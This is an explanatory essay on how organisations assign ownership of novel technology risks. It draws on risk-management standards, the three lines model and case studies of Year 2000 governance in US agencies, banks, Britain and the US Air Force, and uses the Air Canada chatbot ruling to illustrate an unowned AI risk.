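# How organisations assign ownership of novel technology risks, from Y2K to AI

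## What does it mean to own a risk, and why do new risks lack owners?

Organisations manage risk by dividing it among their managers. In a typical company the finance director answers for the accounts, a factory manager for accidents on the factory floor, and the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of protecting computer systems and data, for break-ins to the network. This works fairly well for hazards the company has met before. A new technology can bring a hazard that has not been assigned to anyone, and senior managers then have to decide who will answer for it. They faced that decision in the 1990s over the Year 2000 problem (Y2K), when programs that stored years as two digits could read 2000 as 1900. Bank boards faced a version of it after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and companies that use or build artificial intelligence (AI) face it now.

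Whoever answers for a risk is usually called the risk owner. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk", and the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints this definition in *Risk Management* (2022). Accountability means having to explain what happened and take the consequences. Authority means being able to spend money on the problem, change how people work, or stop the activity. An owner needs both, because a manager without authority can be blamed for a risk they had no power to control, and one without accountability can take risks whose consequences fall on others.

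Whether a whole department or committee can own a risk is less settled. ISO's vocabulary allows the owner to be an "entity". ISO's *Risk management* guidelines (ISO 31000:2018, now under revision) are narrower. As paraphrased in The Art of Service's *ISO 31000:2018 5.4.3*, they call for top management to identify the individuals who have both accountability and authority. Packt's *Risk Ownership and Accountability*, part of an exam guide for security managers, is stricter still. It recommends naming one senior official, because giving accountability to a department "will circumvent ownership".

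### Doing, answering, advising and checking

*RMG 211*, the Australian Department of Finance's guidance for government bodies, separates four activities that people often confuse. Control owners put safeguards in place and keep them running. Risk owners are accountable for the result, and must monitor the risk, report on it and alert others when it grows. A risk management function designs the organisation's general method for managing risk and advises others on how to use it. Audit committees check whether the system as a whole is sound.

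In an office block, a caretaker tests the fire doors every week, a safety adviser recommends which kind to fit, and an inspector comes once a year. The building manager is accountable for the doors. If the caretaker skips a test and a door jams, the manager cannot pass that accountability to the caretaker or the adviser.

Oversight means watching how other people manage a risk, with the standing to question them but without managing it for them. A check is an independent review when the people doing it do not report to those whose work they check. An overseer can tell the board that the fire doors are inadequate, but the owner decides what to do about them and how much risk to accept. ISO calls this last decision risk acceptance. It is a fair test of ownership, because someone who cannot make that decision is only advising, however senior their title.

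### The three lines model

The best-known scheme for dividing these roles is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published in 2013 and revised in 2020. The IIA replaced that text in July 2026 but kept the basic division. Operating units own the risks of their own work (the first line), a separate risk function supports and challenges them (the second), and internal audit checks both for the board (the third).

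Suppose a bakery asks its bank for a loan to buy ovens. The lending department studies the bakery's accounts, decides whether to lend, and answers for the loss if the bakery cannot repay. The risk function sets limits, such as how much the bank may lend to food businesses in total, reviews a sample of loans, and objects when the lenders get careless. A year later, internal auditors check whether the lenders kept to the limits and, if they did not, whether the risk function noticed. The Nordic bank NOBA describes its own organisation similarly, with business units in the first line and separate risk control and compliance functions in the second.

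In 2020 the IIA insisted that lending staff still own the risk of their loans, even in banks where the law gives the risk function direct access to the board. It also conceded that a risk function is never fully independent of management, because its advice informs management's decisions. Internal audit is independent of management, except when it audits an activity it recently ran.

In practice, the three lines can overlap. Banking.vision's *The three lines model* gives a consultancy's example of a second line that took over routine data checks. The operating departments came to rely on its approvals and eventually no longer saw themselves as fully responsible for whether the data were right. The fix was to hand the routine checks back and leave the second line with standards and spot checks. In the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, a late-2025 survey of audit and risk professionals,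 72% of 3,235 respondents reported that their organisation used the model, yet 32% reported that their head of audit also had second-line duties.

There is little evidence that the model reduces risk. Jonas Schuett, who proposes it for AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), looked for good studies of its effect on risk and found none. The nearest evidence covers only internal audit, and some of it is thin. For example, in a survey of 37 audit heads at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Schuett also relays a common complaint, quoting the scholars Davies and Zhivitskaya, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

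The model has a more basic gap when a risk is new. It divides up the roles once everyone knows whose operation creates the risk, as with a bakery loan, which obviously comes from the lending department. It offers no way to choose the operating unit when five units take part in the operation. The 2026 wording may have made this harder. The risk commentator Norman Marks points out in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that an information security team runs safeguards and also advises others about them, so it fits both the first line and the second.

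### Why new technologies escape the chart

An organisation chart records past decisions about who does what, and a new technology tends to affect several of those roles at once. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and in most organisations each department has its own objectives. A technology that several departments share makes each department's objectives a little less certain, but no department assesses the combined risk.

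The harms also don't fit existing categories. Companies list things that can go wrong, such as theft, injury, fraud or system failure, and assign each to a department. Few of the older lists include software that runs perfectly but gives bad advice. Schuett found the same uncertainty about who should own AI risks, with researchers, lawyers and a governance team all plausible candidates.

Poor visibility may also leave new risks without owners. The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026), a newsletter for boards, warns that risks to the whole organisation become harder to detect when each function keeps its information to itself. It cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which 60% said their organisation had not started joining up its checks or was at an early stage, and 9% reported a mature effort. Wolters Kluwer, which sells software for such work, ran the survey,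 so the figures may overstate the problem. Incentives probably make things worse. A manager who volunteers to own a new hazard gets the blame if it goes wrong, and may get no extra budget for taking it on.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the underlying difficulty the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) extends the argument to companies. On the standard view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. In a large organisation, nearly everyone has an excuse, such as not knowing what other departments were doing or believing that somebody else would have done the same. Thompson rejects the second excuse because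 if it cleared one person, it would clear everyone in turn. But he accepts that even after each person has taken a fair share of blame, the shares may not add up to the harm. Blaming only the organisation does not solve the problem, because it makes all the members equally guilty or excuses them all.

He proposes that an organisation settle responsibility in advance by assigning particular people to monitor and correct its structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if those people fail. These overseers should be both independent and knowledgeable, but he admits that the two qualities are hard to combine, because inside knowledge tends to come from closeness to the people under scrutiny. He also sees the irony of adding people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved, though the new people would have precisely defined duties.

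### Unowned and misplaced risks

A risk is unowned if several departments are involved but none is answerable for it, and misplaced if it has been assigned to a department that lacks the knowledge, authority or independence to manage it.

In Thompson's account of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which began with an explosion that killed 11 workers, several government agencies oversaw offshore drilling and none had overall authority. The main regulator had orders both to encourage drilling and to keep it safe, and Thompson argues that the first task would probably have crowded out the second even if the agency had been honest. The agency was not honest, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the design of the oversight. Thompson offers his cases as sketches, and they are best read that way. In another case, the United States created a single director to coordinate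 its intelligence agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that official never received the powers over budgets and staff that the job required.

Departments can also fail to take responsibility for much smaller mistakes. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already flown could still claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,600, claimed the refund and did not get it, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words".

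British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02.

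That settled which company had to pay, but not who inside the company should have been checking the chatbot's answers. Air Canada's internal arrangements are not public, and the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The following example therefore illustrates what could happen at any company with a similar chatbot, and makes no claim about Air Canada.

The customer service department could point out that it trains and supervises people and did not build the chatbot. The IT department could show that the software was online and responding all day, and add that it is not responsible for fare rules. The legal department had approved the page on bereavement travel, which was correct. Nobody had sent the lawyers the chatbot's answers, and if the software composes a new answer each time, there is no fixed text to approve. The security team had no intruder or leaked data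 to report. All four statements could be true, but the risk has no owner, because nobody has the job of comparing the chatbot's answers with the fare rules and nobody clearly has the power to switch the chatbot off when they disagree.

Suppose that, after the first complaint, the managers give the chatbot to IT because it is software. IT is the wrong owner because it does not know the fare rules and cannot decide whether the company will honour a wrong answer. The managers could instead choose the manager whose bonus depends on how many telephone calls the chatbot saves. That person may well have the knowledge and the authority, but has a reason not to look too hard for errors. In both cases the risk now has a named owner, so the other departments may stop worrying about it.

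### Five arrangements

Organisations have five main ways to place a new risk, and they can combine them. The chatbot is a useful test of each.

- An existing department can take it on, under its usual head. For a chatbot that might be the head of customer service or the chief information officer (CIO), the executive in charge of the organisation's computer systems and data. This is quick and needs no new budget line. The danger is that the risk goes to whoever is nearest.

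- A programme office is a temporary central team that directs work on one problem across all departments. It normally needs an executive sponsor, a senior manager who answers to the head of the organisation for the programme and can commit money and staff. It suits a problem with an end date. A chatbot can go on giving wrong answers for as long as it is on the website.

- A new specialist officer puts the knowledge in one place and gives everyone a name to call. The current example is the chief AI officer, an executive in charge of an organisation's use of AI and often of both its adoption and its risks. That pairing looks a good deal like the drilling regulator's two conflicting tasks, and a new title can also arrive without any powers, as it did for the intelligence director.

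- An independent central risk function can look across departments and has no sales target for the chatbot. Its head is often a chief risk officer (CRO), the executive in charge of an organisation-wide risk function, a post most common in banks and insurers. In the IIA's survey, 35% of separate risk functions reported mainly to a CRO and 20% to the chief executive. Distance from the work can cost it knowledge, though, and under the three lines model it is not the owner anyway: some operating manager still has to answer for what the chatbot tells customers.

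- A committee can bring customer service, IT, legal and security into one room, where somebody might notice that nobody is reading the chatbot's answers. By the exam guide's rule it cannot own the risk at all. Under ISO's looser wording it can, provided that it has the power to correct the chatbot or take it down. A committee that can only recommend leaves the risk where it was.

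## Who was put in charge of the Year 2000 problem?

At first nobody chose an owner for the Year 2000 problem, and it stayed with the people who wrote the programs. Because computer storage was expensive, programmers had stored years as two digits and written programs that treated every year as beginning with 19. This did no harm until a program had to compare dates on either side of 2000. *Solving the Year 2000 Dilemma* (Smith, 1997), a guide for accountants, gives the example of a program that calculates the age of someone born in 1956. In 1999 it subtracts 56 from 99 and gets 43, but in 2000 it subtracts 56 from 00 and gets −56. Programs that looked several years ahead failed early. Five-year forecasting systems started going wrong in 1996, and the retailer Marks and Spencer lost good corned beef because a computer calculated that it was nearly a hundred years old.

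Smith first heard of the Year 2000 problem in 1983, from a senior colleague at one of the 500 largest US companies. Programmers there already had a policy of fixing the dates in certain programs whenever they opened them for another repair. They also ran all date calculations through one shared routine, which would greatly reduce the later work. The plan was reasonable for a fault 16 years away, though the timing depended on when other repairs were needed. Most companies went on storing two-digit years even after storage became cheap, and Smith blames both the programmers and their managers.

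The two groups also blamed each other. An IT director, writing in FindLaw's *The Year 2000 Problem*, admitted that computer departments had been slow to recognise the fault and kept poor records of their systems. But senior managers had asked for faster and cheaper systems, kept old ones running longer than the computer staff advised, and held down the budget for programmers. Because computer staff understood the systems but senior managers controlled the money, people in a company could know about the fault for years without anyone being able to deal with it.

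The fault also turned up in equipment that computer departments did not run. *The Millennium Threat* (1999), by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, describes organisations that at first treated Y2K as an IT matter. They then found date-reading chips in lifts, telephones, security systems and medical equipment, and realised that a supplier's failure could stop them too. At Dallas Water Utilities in 1997, Smith found that the manager of microsystems was in charge of everything except the mainframe, from desktop computers to the controls on pumps around the city. The manager had to trace the manufacturers of equipment from the 1960s and 1970s. Staff watched the pumps closely and could override the controls, so the arrangement may have been safe enough, but the utility seems to have given him the risk because his job was the closest to it.

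### The structure GAO recommended

The US government's template for organising Y2K work was a draft guide, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), from GAO, then the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A 1996 congressional survey of 24 agencies had found that only nine had a Y2K plan and only seven had estimated the cost. GAO told agencies that Y2K was "primarily a business problem" and that they should manage it across the whole organisation. It divided the work into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation (testing) and implementation.

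The table shows who was to do what. GAO often wrote only that "the agency" should act, so some entries in the last column are inferences from the rest of the guide.

| Step | What GAO told agencies to do | Who was to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive sponsorship | Win senior managers' support and record it in a policy directive or charter | The CIO made the case, and senior managers gave their backing as a group |
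| Direction | Set up an agency-wide programme office | A programme manager |
| Priorities | Settle conflicts between operating areas quickly | A council of executives |
| Inventory | List every system in each area of business, with its owner and its links to other systems | The programme team, with named contacts in each area |
| Ranking | Order systems by their importance to the business and the date they would probably fail | The agency, with the council handling disputes |
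| Repair | Convert, replace or retire each system | Project teams of programmers, operating staff and contract specialists |
| Testing | Test each module alone, then linked modules, then the whole system, then the system with live data | Project teams and staff from the business areas |
| Independent review | Consider having someone verify the programme | Quality assurance staff, helped by internal auditors |
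| Contingency plans | Prepare manual or contracted procedures to keep essential work going | No named post |

GAO asked for executive "sponsorship" but not for a single named sponsor. A council of executives can settle disputes without any one member being accountable for the result. Independent review was optional, and the suggested reviewers worked for the agency whose programme they would check.

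The largest decisions were about which systems to fix first. GAO expected testing alone to take more than a year and over half of the budget, and it warned that agencies might not have the time or staff to fix everything. An agency that left a minor system until last was accepting the risk that the system would fail. If owning a risk means having the power to accept it, the owner was whoever had the final say on the order, which in GAO's scheme was probably the council.

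GAO made the CIO responsible for explaining the problem, choosing an approach and mobilising resources, though the post often lacked standing. In Dean's *Y2K Work Changed Course of IT*, Kathy Adams, a former systems executive at the Social Security Administration, said that IT departments generally had no direct line to the head of their agency before Y2K. A CIO in that position could be blamed for a late programme without having the power to make other departments hand over their best people.

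### How the federal government moved responsibility upwards

Over the next two years responsibility moved from CIOs to agency heads. The fullest account is GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), which reviews the lessons of the episode. Officials had started an interagency working group in late 1995, and a House subcommittee under Stephen Horn held the first congressional hearing in April 1996, but progress was still slow. In May 1997 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, reported that 21% of the critical systems at 24 major departments and agencies were ready for 2000. In December 1999 it reported 99.9%.

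The improvement was very large, but both figures depend on the agencies' own reports and on which systems each agency called critical. GAO disputed the Navy's count of 812 critical systems, according to Route Fifty's *Navy needs cohesive strategy for year 2000 fixes, GAO report says*. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met the government's goal of finishing by March 1999.

OMB and Congress made it hard for agency heads to leave the Year 2000 problem to their computer departments. OMB demanded quarterly reports from May 1997 and soon sorted the agencies into three tiers: four showed too little progress, 12 caused concern and eight seemed to be on course. In mid-1998 it told the agencies in the two weaker tiers to report monthly. Horn's subcommittee gave each agency a letter grade, and the government as a whole finished with a B+. The Department of Energy told GAO that the report cards had caught senior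 managers' attention.

President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, under John Koskinen, a former deputy director of OMB. At the same time he made the head of every agency responsible for giving Y2K the highest priority. Agency heads had to get their systems ready, while Koskinen oversaw their progress, spoke for the government and coordinated with states, companies and other countries. The Council did not direct the repairs, so it was not a full programme office.

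Koskinen explained in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* that he visited each agency head and said they could send anyone to the Council who knew the agency broadly and could make decisions on the spot. The members listed 25 areas outside the federal government where failures would hurt the country, and asked the relevant agency to lead a working group with each industry, such as the Federal Reserve for finance. Koskinen also told governors, mayors and company presidents that they did not need to understand the problem. They only had to ask about progress at every senior meeting, because the people responsible would then want something to report.

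He called it the "greatest bag holder job in the world", because people would ask what the fuss had been about if all went well and would look for him if it did not. He also thought he might have been the only person willing to take it. This is one man's recollection 20 years later, but it fits the worry that managers gain little by volunteering to manage a new hazard.

Congress and OMB controlled the emergency money for Y2K. Congress provided $3.35 billion in October 1998, and OMB had to approve each request. The Treasury Department told GAO that some of its critical systems would not have been ready without this money and the freedom to move its own resources around. Programmes such as food stamps depended on several agencies and on the states, so no single agency could fix them alone. In March 1999, with nine months left, OMB named a lead agency for each of the 42 programmes (later 43)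 that mattered most to the public.

### Aviation, Medicare and Defense

In January 1998 GAO found the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, severely behind on Y2K. Nobody was managing the work centrally, the list of critical systems was incomplete, and there was no strategy or schedule for repairing them. The FAA then set up a strong programme office to guide and oversee its operating divisions. Koskinen joined the monthly Y2K meetings held by the Secretary of Transportation and the head of the FAA. By September 1999 GAO judged the agency's progress excellent.

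Y2K preparations at Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, improved after its administrator took charge of them. GAO criticised the Health Care Financing Administration, which ran the scheme, in May 1997 and again in September 1998. By February 1999 the administrator had made Y2K the agency's top priority, and outside reviewers were finding faults at the contractors that processed claims. The agency also contacted about 1.2 million doctors, hospitals and other providers directly, for the first time, but it had no control over their computers. By mid-February 2000 its contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, most of them from providers that had not upgraded their systems.

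The Department of Defense changed course later. In mid-1998 the Navy CIO's office had five full-time staff overseeing repairs to more than 2,000 systems and 300,000 computers, Route Fifty reported. GAO criticised the Navy for leaving the work to its separate commands without first setting up an effective programme office. The Navy agreed and doubled the staff to ten, which still looks small for the job. That summer the department's leaders concluded that Y2K was a "chief executive officer" problem, and in August the Secretary of Defense ordered them to treat it as a major threat to military readiness.

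The department later called this the turning point. It then ran 36 operational evaluations and 31 major tests of whole chains of systems, while its inspector general and the services' auditors issued more than 200 reports on progress. One of the Navy CIO's deputies told Dean that the Navy eventually made policy centrally and left commanders and system owners to carry it out. The Air Force found that assigning the work lower down could still be difficult.

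All three organisations did better after someone senior took charge. But in the same period they faced closer scrutiny, a nearer deadline and, from late 1998, a new source of money, so the cases cannot show how much the change of owner contributed. The evidence also comes largely from people with an interest in how the work was judged. GAO drew its lessons partly from a meeting of 22 people, many of whom had run or overseen the work, and partly from nine agencies' formal accounts, which it did not verify.

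GAO and OMB disagreed about what to do next. GAO suggested that Congress create a permanent CIO for the whole federal government, partly because Koskinen's full-time attention had worked so well. It feared that the OMB officials who already had this duty were too busy with others. OMB replied that the Council had dealt with one problem for a limited time and that Y2K, with its fixed deadline, was much simpler than a changing threat such as computer security. OMB's caution seems reasonable, because agency heads may be willing to make one problem their top priority for two years but not indefinitely. But GAO's worry applies to any new risk assigned to someone with many other duties, whether or not there is a deadline.

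### What regulators required of companies

No equivalent of Koskinen's Council had authority over private companies, but banks had examiners. In May 1997 the main US bank regulators wrote jointly to chief executives through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which they used to set common standards. *Year 2000 Project Management Awareness* (1997) told banks that Y2K projects would need "executive management sponsorship", a programme team and clear accountability. By the end of 1998, banks were to have finished most of their programming changes for critical systems and have testing well under way. The regulators planned to review every institution by mid-1998, starting with those that had not begun.

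Seven months later they wrote again, this time to boards of directors as well. In the FDIC's *Safety and Soundness Guidelines Concerning the Year 2000 Business Risk* (1997), which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation circulated, they worried that many institutions still saw Y2K "solely as an information system (IS) problem". They gave the board and the managers separate duties:

- Senior managers had to run the project from day to day, under a plan that named the individuals responsible for each phase.
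- The board had to oversee the project and provide enough money and staff. It had to demand a progress report at least every quarter, and immediate notice if the project missed a critical target.
- Board minutes were to record any important action on Y2K, and board reports had to be available to examiners.

In May 1998 the FFIEC added that boards and senior managers should give contingency plans high priority. Of all the Y2K schemes, the FFIEC's comes closest to naming a risk owner with both accountability and authority. It also included a check by people outside the bank, which GAO's draft had not required of federal agencies.

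The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, similarly required brokers to report whether their boards had approved and funded a written repair plan, and which levels of management were responsible for the work. The SEC had originally proposed a stricter question, which was whether a board member was responsible for carrying out the plan. Larger brokers also had to file an independent accountant's report on how they were handling Y2K, according to FINRA's *Y2000 Update* (1998), a notice to brokers. This was a fairly light form of independent review, because the rules did not require a formal audit-style opinion.

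For public companies in general, the SEC relied on disclosure. In its *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998), the SEC told them to describe their readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. Investors would learn how far the work had got, but not necessarily who was in charge.

### What companies did

Chase Manhattan, one of the largest US banks, had a programme office of the kind GAO recommended. Smith describes it as a clearing house that coordinated the whole project and worked with the IT division and the business units. The bank started work in 1995, though it had already had to patch its bond-trading and loan systems. It expected to spend up to $250 million from its existing technology budget of $1.8 billion a year. It allotted 10% of the effort to assessment, 30% to repairs and 60% to testing. Employees would be able to search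 a shared database to see which software was safe.

Smith wrote in 1997, before most of this work was done, and does not report who ran the office, whom that person answered to, or whether the office could overrule a business unit. The account shows that Chase had a central team and a large budget, but not that the team owned the risk.

The surveys of the time do not settle who led the Y2K work at other firms, because they measured other things. The SEC found that 10% of annual reports in early 1997 contained the phrase "Year 2000", and 70% did after it tightened its guidance in January 1998. Its staff then read the disclosures of 1,023 companies and judged many less detailed than investors would expect. The Information Technology Association of America, a trade group, found that 44% of the companies that answered its survey had already had Y2K disruptions.

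Several common claims about private firms are therefore weaker than they sound:

- *Boards took charge of Y2K.* For banks, there is good evidence that regulators demanded this and planned to check. The demands themselves do not show how many boards did more than receive the reports, and most companies outside finance had no examiner at all.

- *Companies set up programme offices.* Chase did. A checklist on FindLaw, which closely follows GAO's guide, advised companies to obtain a directive from the chief executive and a supporting resolution from the board. This shows what advisers recommended to companies, which may differ from what companies did.

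- *Responsibility moved from IT to senior management.* The federal record supports this quite well. For companies it rests mainly on regulators' letters and on advice from people who were urging firms to make the change.

### Britain's task forces

The British government began by treating Y2K as a matter of publicity. The Department of Trade and Industry took the lead, and Taskforce 2000, a small body with government and industry backing, warned businesses about the problem. Its director, Robin Guenier, had £250,000 from the government and worked from home, according to Tech Monitor. He claimed that only 20% of large businesses and 10% of medium-sized ones had started work. These figures are hard to rely on because his job was to cause alarm. Still, Barker (1997), in *1997 REVIEW*, gave his team much of the credit for making the public aware of Y2K.

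In September 1997 the government announced that Taskforce 2000 would be replaced by Action 2000, a company sponsored by the same department and chaired by Don Cruickshank, the head of the telecommunications regulator. The Independent's *Computers* reported that it had a budget of £1 million a year, and that a Conservative spokeswoman complained ministers had wasted time by making the change. A columnist in Computing's *Perspective* objected that Taskforce 2000 had been a maverick that could press the government for money, while Action 2000 answered to the government. Guenier kept Taskforce 2000 going with the support of 20 large companies. The Register's *Year 2000 bug-busters bust up in UK brouhaha* (1999) recounts that in March 1999 he was still attacking Action 2000 for failing to educate businesses and the public, though he was not a neutral judge, since it had displaced his own organisation.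 Neither organisation owned the risk, because neither could order a company to repair anything.

A larger change came in March 1998, when the Prime Minister set the aim of "no material disruption" to essential public services. A group of ministers would coordinate the work, helped by a new Year 2000 Team in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. By November the team reported to Margaret Beckett, who told Parliament that she was the Cabinet minister responsible for coordinating policy (Hansard, 1998). As in the United States, each department remained responsible for its own systems. The Cabinet Office sent out questionnaires about every three months, and the answers were discouraging. The National Audit Office found that in March 1999 only 11% of central government bodies expected to finish testing and repairs by the April target, although 90% expected to finish by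 the end of September.

The most original part of the British scheme dealt with services that no single organisation controlled. Consultants listed 58 essential national activities, from selling food to forecasting the weather, and broke them down into about 1,000 processes. For each activity, Action 2000 identified a "Responsible Body" to commission an assessment and publish the results. The service's operator, the Responsible Body and the assessor were normally separate. Assessors rated services red, amber or blue. Action 2000 avoided green because people might have taken it as a guarantee.

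Railways were a hard case because privatisation had divided them among many companies. Railtrack, which owned the track, set up a Y2K unit at the start of 1997 and helped to create a Rail Millennium Programme Office for the whole industry later that year. The Railway Inspectorate checked safety and rated it blue. The industry rated itself amber on keeping the trains running, and the Rail Regulator hired the consultants W S Atkins to check. That rating was still amber in April 1999, mainly because the companies shared systems that depended on outside suppliers.

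Despite its name, a Responsible Body was answerable for finding out whether a service was ready, while the companies that ran the service were answerable for making it ready. British Columbia divided responsibility more clearly, according to its former CIO in Canadian Government Executive. The province made the deputy minister at the head of each ministry accountable for Y2K there, and the work was complete only when that person had signed off both the repairs and the contingency plan. The CIO set the standards and coordinated the work. When officials asked for a list of critical systems, the deputy ministers listed many, perhaps hoping for money to replace old equipment. When they learned that the government would publish progress reports on the top-ranked systems, they hurried to take some of theirs off the list.

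## Why was Y2K hard to assign inside the US Air Force?

After January 2000 passed quietly, few researchers studied how organisations had managed Y2K. The main exception is a study of the US Air Force, which had 108 bases. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Midnight Crossing* put the service's Y2K costs at $1.16 billion, nearly half of the Defense Department's total. Mark Haselkorn of the University of Washington describes the Air Force's response in the National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007). He calls it perhaps the most detailed public case study of one organisation's response to Y2K.

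The Council, which advises the federal government on science and technology, began planning the work in mid-1998. It expected serious failures and hoped to learn from them how an enemy might disable computer networks. When few failures occurred, Haselkorn wrote instead about how a large organisation manages systems that its units share.

He interviewed staff at Scott Air Force Base in Illinois and Yokota Air Base in Japan in late 1999, and returned to both in early 2000. He also spoke to the commands and headquarters units that set policy, and drew on a day-long workshop in Washington in April 2000, where many of the managers met for the first time. He identifies the people he quotes by unit, not by name.

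Haselkorn says he did not evaluate the Air Force's response, because that would have required a wider look at the service and a comparison with similar organisations. The Air Force helped to pay for the study, but its staff complain so freely that the funding does not seem to have made them cautious. The bigger weakness is that he visited only two bases, both home to transport units, and relied on people who were often judging their own superiors.

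### How shared systems lost their owners

Y2K was hard to assign partly because staff often could not tell where a computer system ended or who was using it. Responsibility could be unclear even for a building. During one visit to Scott Air Force Base, the commander pointed out a roof across the street that did not meet the building code. At least three groups had a part in the project, and nobody was sure who had to fix it. Haselkorn tells this story in his opening chapter, *Background*, as an example of an easier case, since anyone can see where a roof begins and ends, and repairing it does not change the other roofs on the base.

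One unit might pay for a system and develop it with a contractor, several others might use it, and another might support it. The Air Force's inventory had separate boxes for a system's sponsor, its owner and the office managing its development. Units had to work out for themselves whose names to enter, according to *Managing ICT Complexity*, a chapter on information and communication technology (ICT). Air Mobility Command, which runs the transport aircraft, argued for months with the Electronic Systems Center, a unit on the purchasing side, over who owned certain software.

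Local units normally tried to control the systems they depended on, but when owning a system meant having to check it for Y2K faults, some were happy for it to belong to someone else. The chapter *Aligning Organizational and ICT Strategies* gives the clearest example. The communications squadron at Yokota regarded 70% of its systems as outside local control because the units that managed them were elsewhere, and concluded that 70% of its assessment "was already done". One of these was C2IPS, a command and control system. The squadron had no access to its workings and took the central managers' word that it was ready. Staff at Scott said that systems the base used but did not own, such as C2IPS, appeared in a database but not in the inventory.

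The squadron's position was reasonable, since it could not have repaired C2IPS. But the central managers could not easily see how their software would run at Yokota, which still had copper wiring and slow modems and was second to last in line for new equipment. Haselkorn concludes that neither side could take full responsibility for a shared system.

The most difficult faults lay between systems. For example, a supply program might start sending four-digit years to a cargo-planning program that still expected two. Each program could pass its own test, and both owners could truthfully report that their system worked, but the cargo dates would still be wrong. Nextgov's *Air Force's costs soar skyward* (1998) reported that GAO criticised the Air Force in early 1998 for failing to identify how its computers connected with one another.

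Budgeting made ownership even harder to assign. Accountants wanted a clear owner for every project, so the unit that paid for a system tended to become its owner on paper, even if another unit ran it day to day. The connections between systems had no budget and so no obvious owner. Users who had to pay for Y2K repairs often resented them, because the money would otherwise have gone to improvements they wanted.

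Money also affected which systems counted as critical. Staff at the Air Force Communications Agency recalled that at first every unit called its systems critical. When the Secretary of Defense's office gave critical systems extra work and a deadline, units stopped calling many of them critical. When Congress's money was about to go to critical systems first, units called them all critical again. British Columbia's ministries had done much the same with their lists.

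The official counts are therefore hard to trust. Government Executive's *Air Force Y2K Costs May Rise* (1998) reported that the Air Force had classed 550 systems as critical when auditors identified another 1,600. Route Fifty's *The Air Force vows to be 2000-ready, on time* (1998) reported that by August 1998 the official count was 455, and that the Air Force had not finished work on any of them.

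### Too many bosses

The Air Force normally names a single point of contact for each issue, who gives general guidance and leaves local units to apply it. For Y2K, units had several points of contact. According to one Air Mobility Command office, there was no policy in October 1997. A month later, everyone was to report to the unit hosting them on their base, and by spring 1998 everyone was to report up their own chain of command.

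The same office said that when a command found and fixed a fault, the Air Force would issue a different policy for fixing it about three months later. Three months after that, the Defense Department would order the checks again in another format. The command became reluctant to issue any policy of its own. Its headquarters also had to answer to three reporting chains, which wanted much the same information in different forms.

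The medical group at Scott estimated that it had spent 20,000 hours on Y2K when 12,000 should have been enough. One medical division, possibly the same one, took orders from five units and thought about half of its effort went on dealing with them. These are rough estimates from people with good reason to be annoyed, and Haselkorn gives no time records to support them, but both suggest that the waste was large.

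Although there were five bosses, no one owned the risk. Each boss could demand a report, but none could settle a disagreement with the others. In one case, the logistics staff at Yokota did not install a software patch after two chains of command had issued conflicting instructions.

As more senior officers became involved, they became less willing to accept any risk. Software managers were used to faulty programs and wanted to concentrate on the faults that mattered. *Managing ICT Risk*, a later chapter, describes a review board that one unit set up to judge how likely each program was to fail. The unit's superiors rejected the idea, and the unit summarised their answer as "Any risk at all, forget it". Logistics staff at Yokota spent months on an inventory that included checking whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was ready for 2000.

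In the most extreme example, developers added a single carriage return to a program of about 500,000 lines. They then had to retest the whole program for Y2K and get independent verification and a lieutenant general's approval. During a freeze on changes around the new year, the same unit went from more than one software release a week to fewer than one every three months. Managers warned that a surge of delayed changes would follow, but it did not, so the freeze may have done less harm than they feared.

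The software managers, who knew enough to judge which risks were worth accepting, lost the authority to accept them. The generals who had that authority thought they would have to answer for any failure, however unlikely.

### A sergeant at Yokota and a commander at Scott

Each base had a working group of people from departments that rarely dealt with each other. At Yokota, a technical sergeant from the communications staff ran the base's Y2K programme. A colleague in the communications squadron said the sergeant lacked the rank for the job and had no experience of getting all the departments on a base involved. An official at Air Mobility Command's headquarters said the problem was more widespread. A group got good people if each department head supported it and struggled otherwise, because there was "no central, formal power behind it".

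Staff at Scott Air Force Base were much happier. Before Y2K, information could take three weeks to reach the commander of the wing, the main flying unit on the base. During Y2K, the people doing the work briefed the commander directly every week. One officer thought the groups worked because superiors had personally called wing commanders to account for Y2K.

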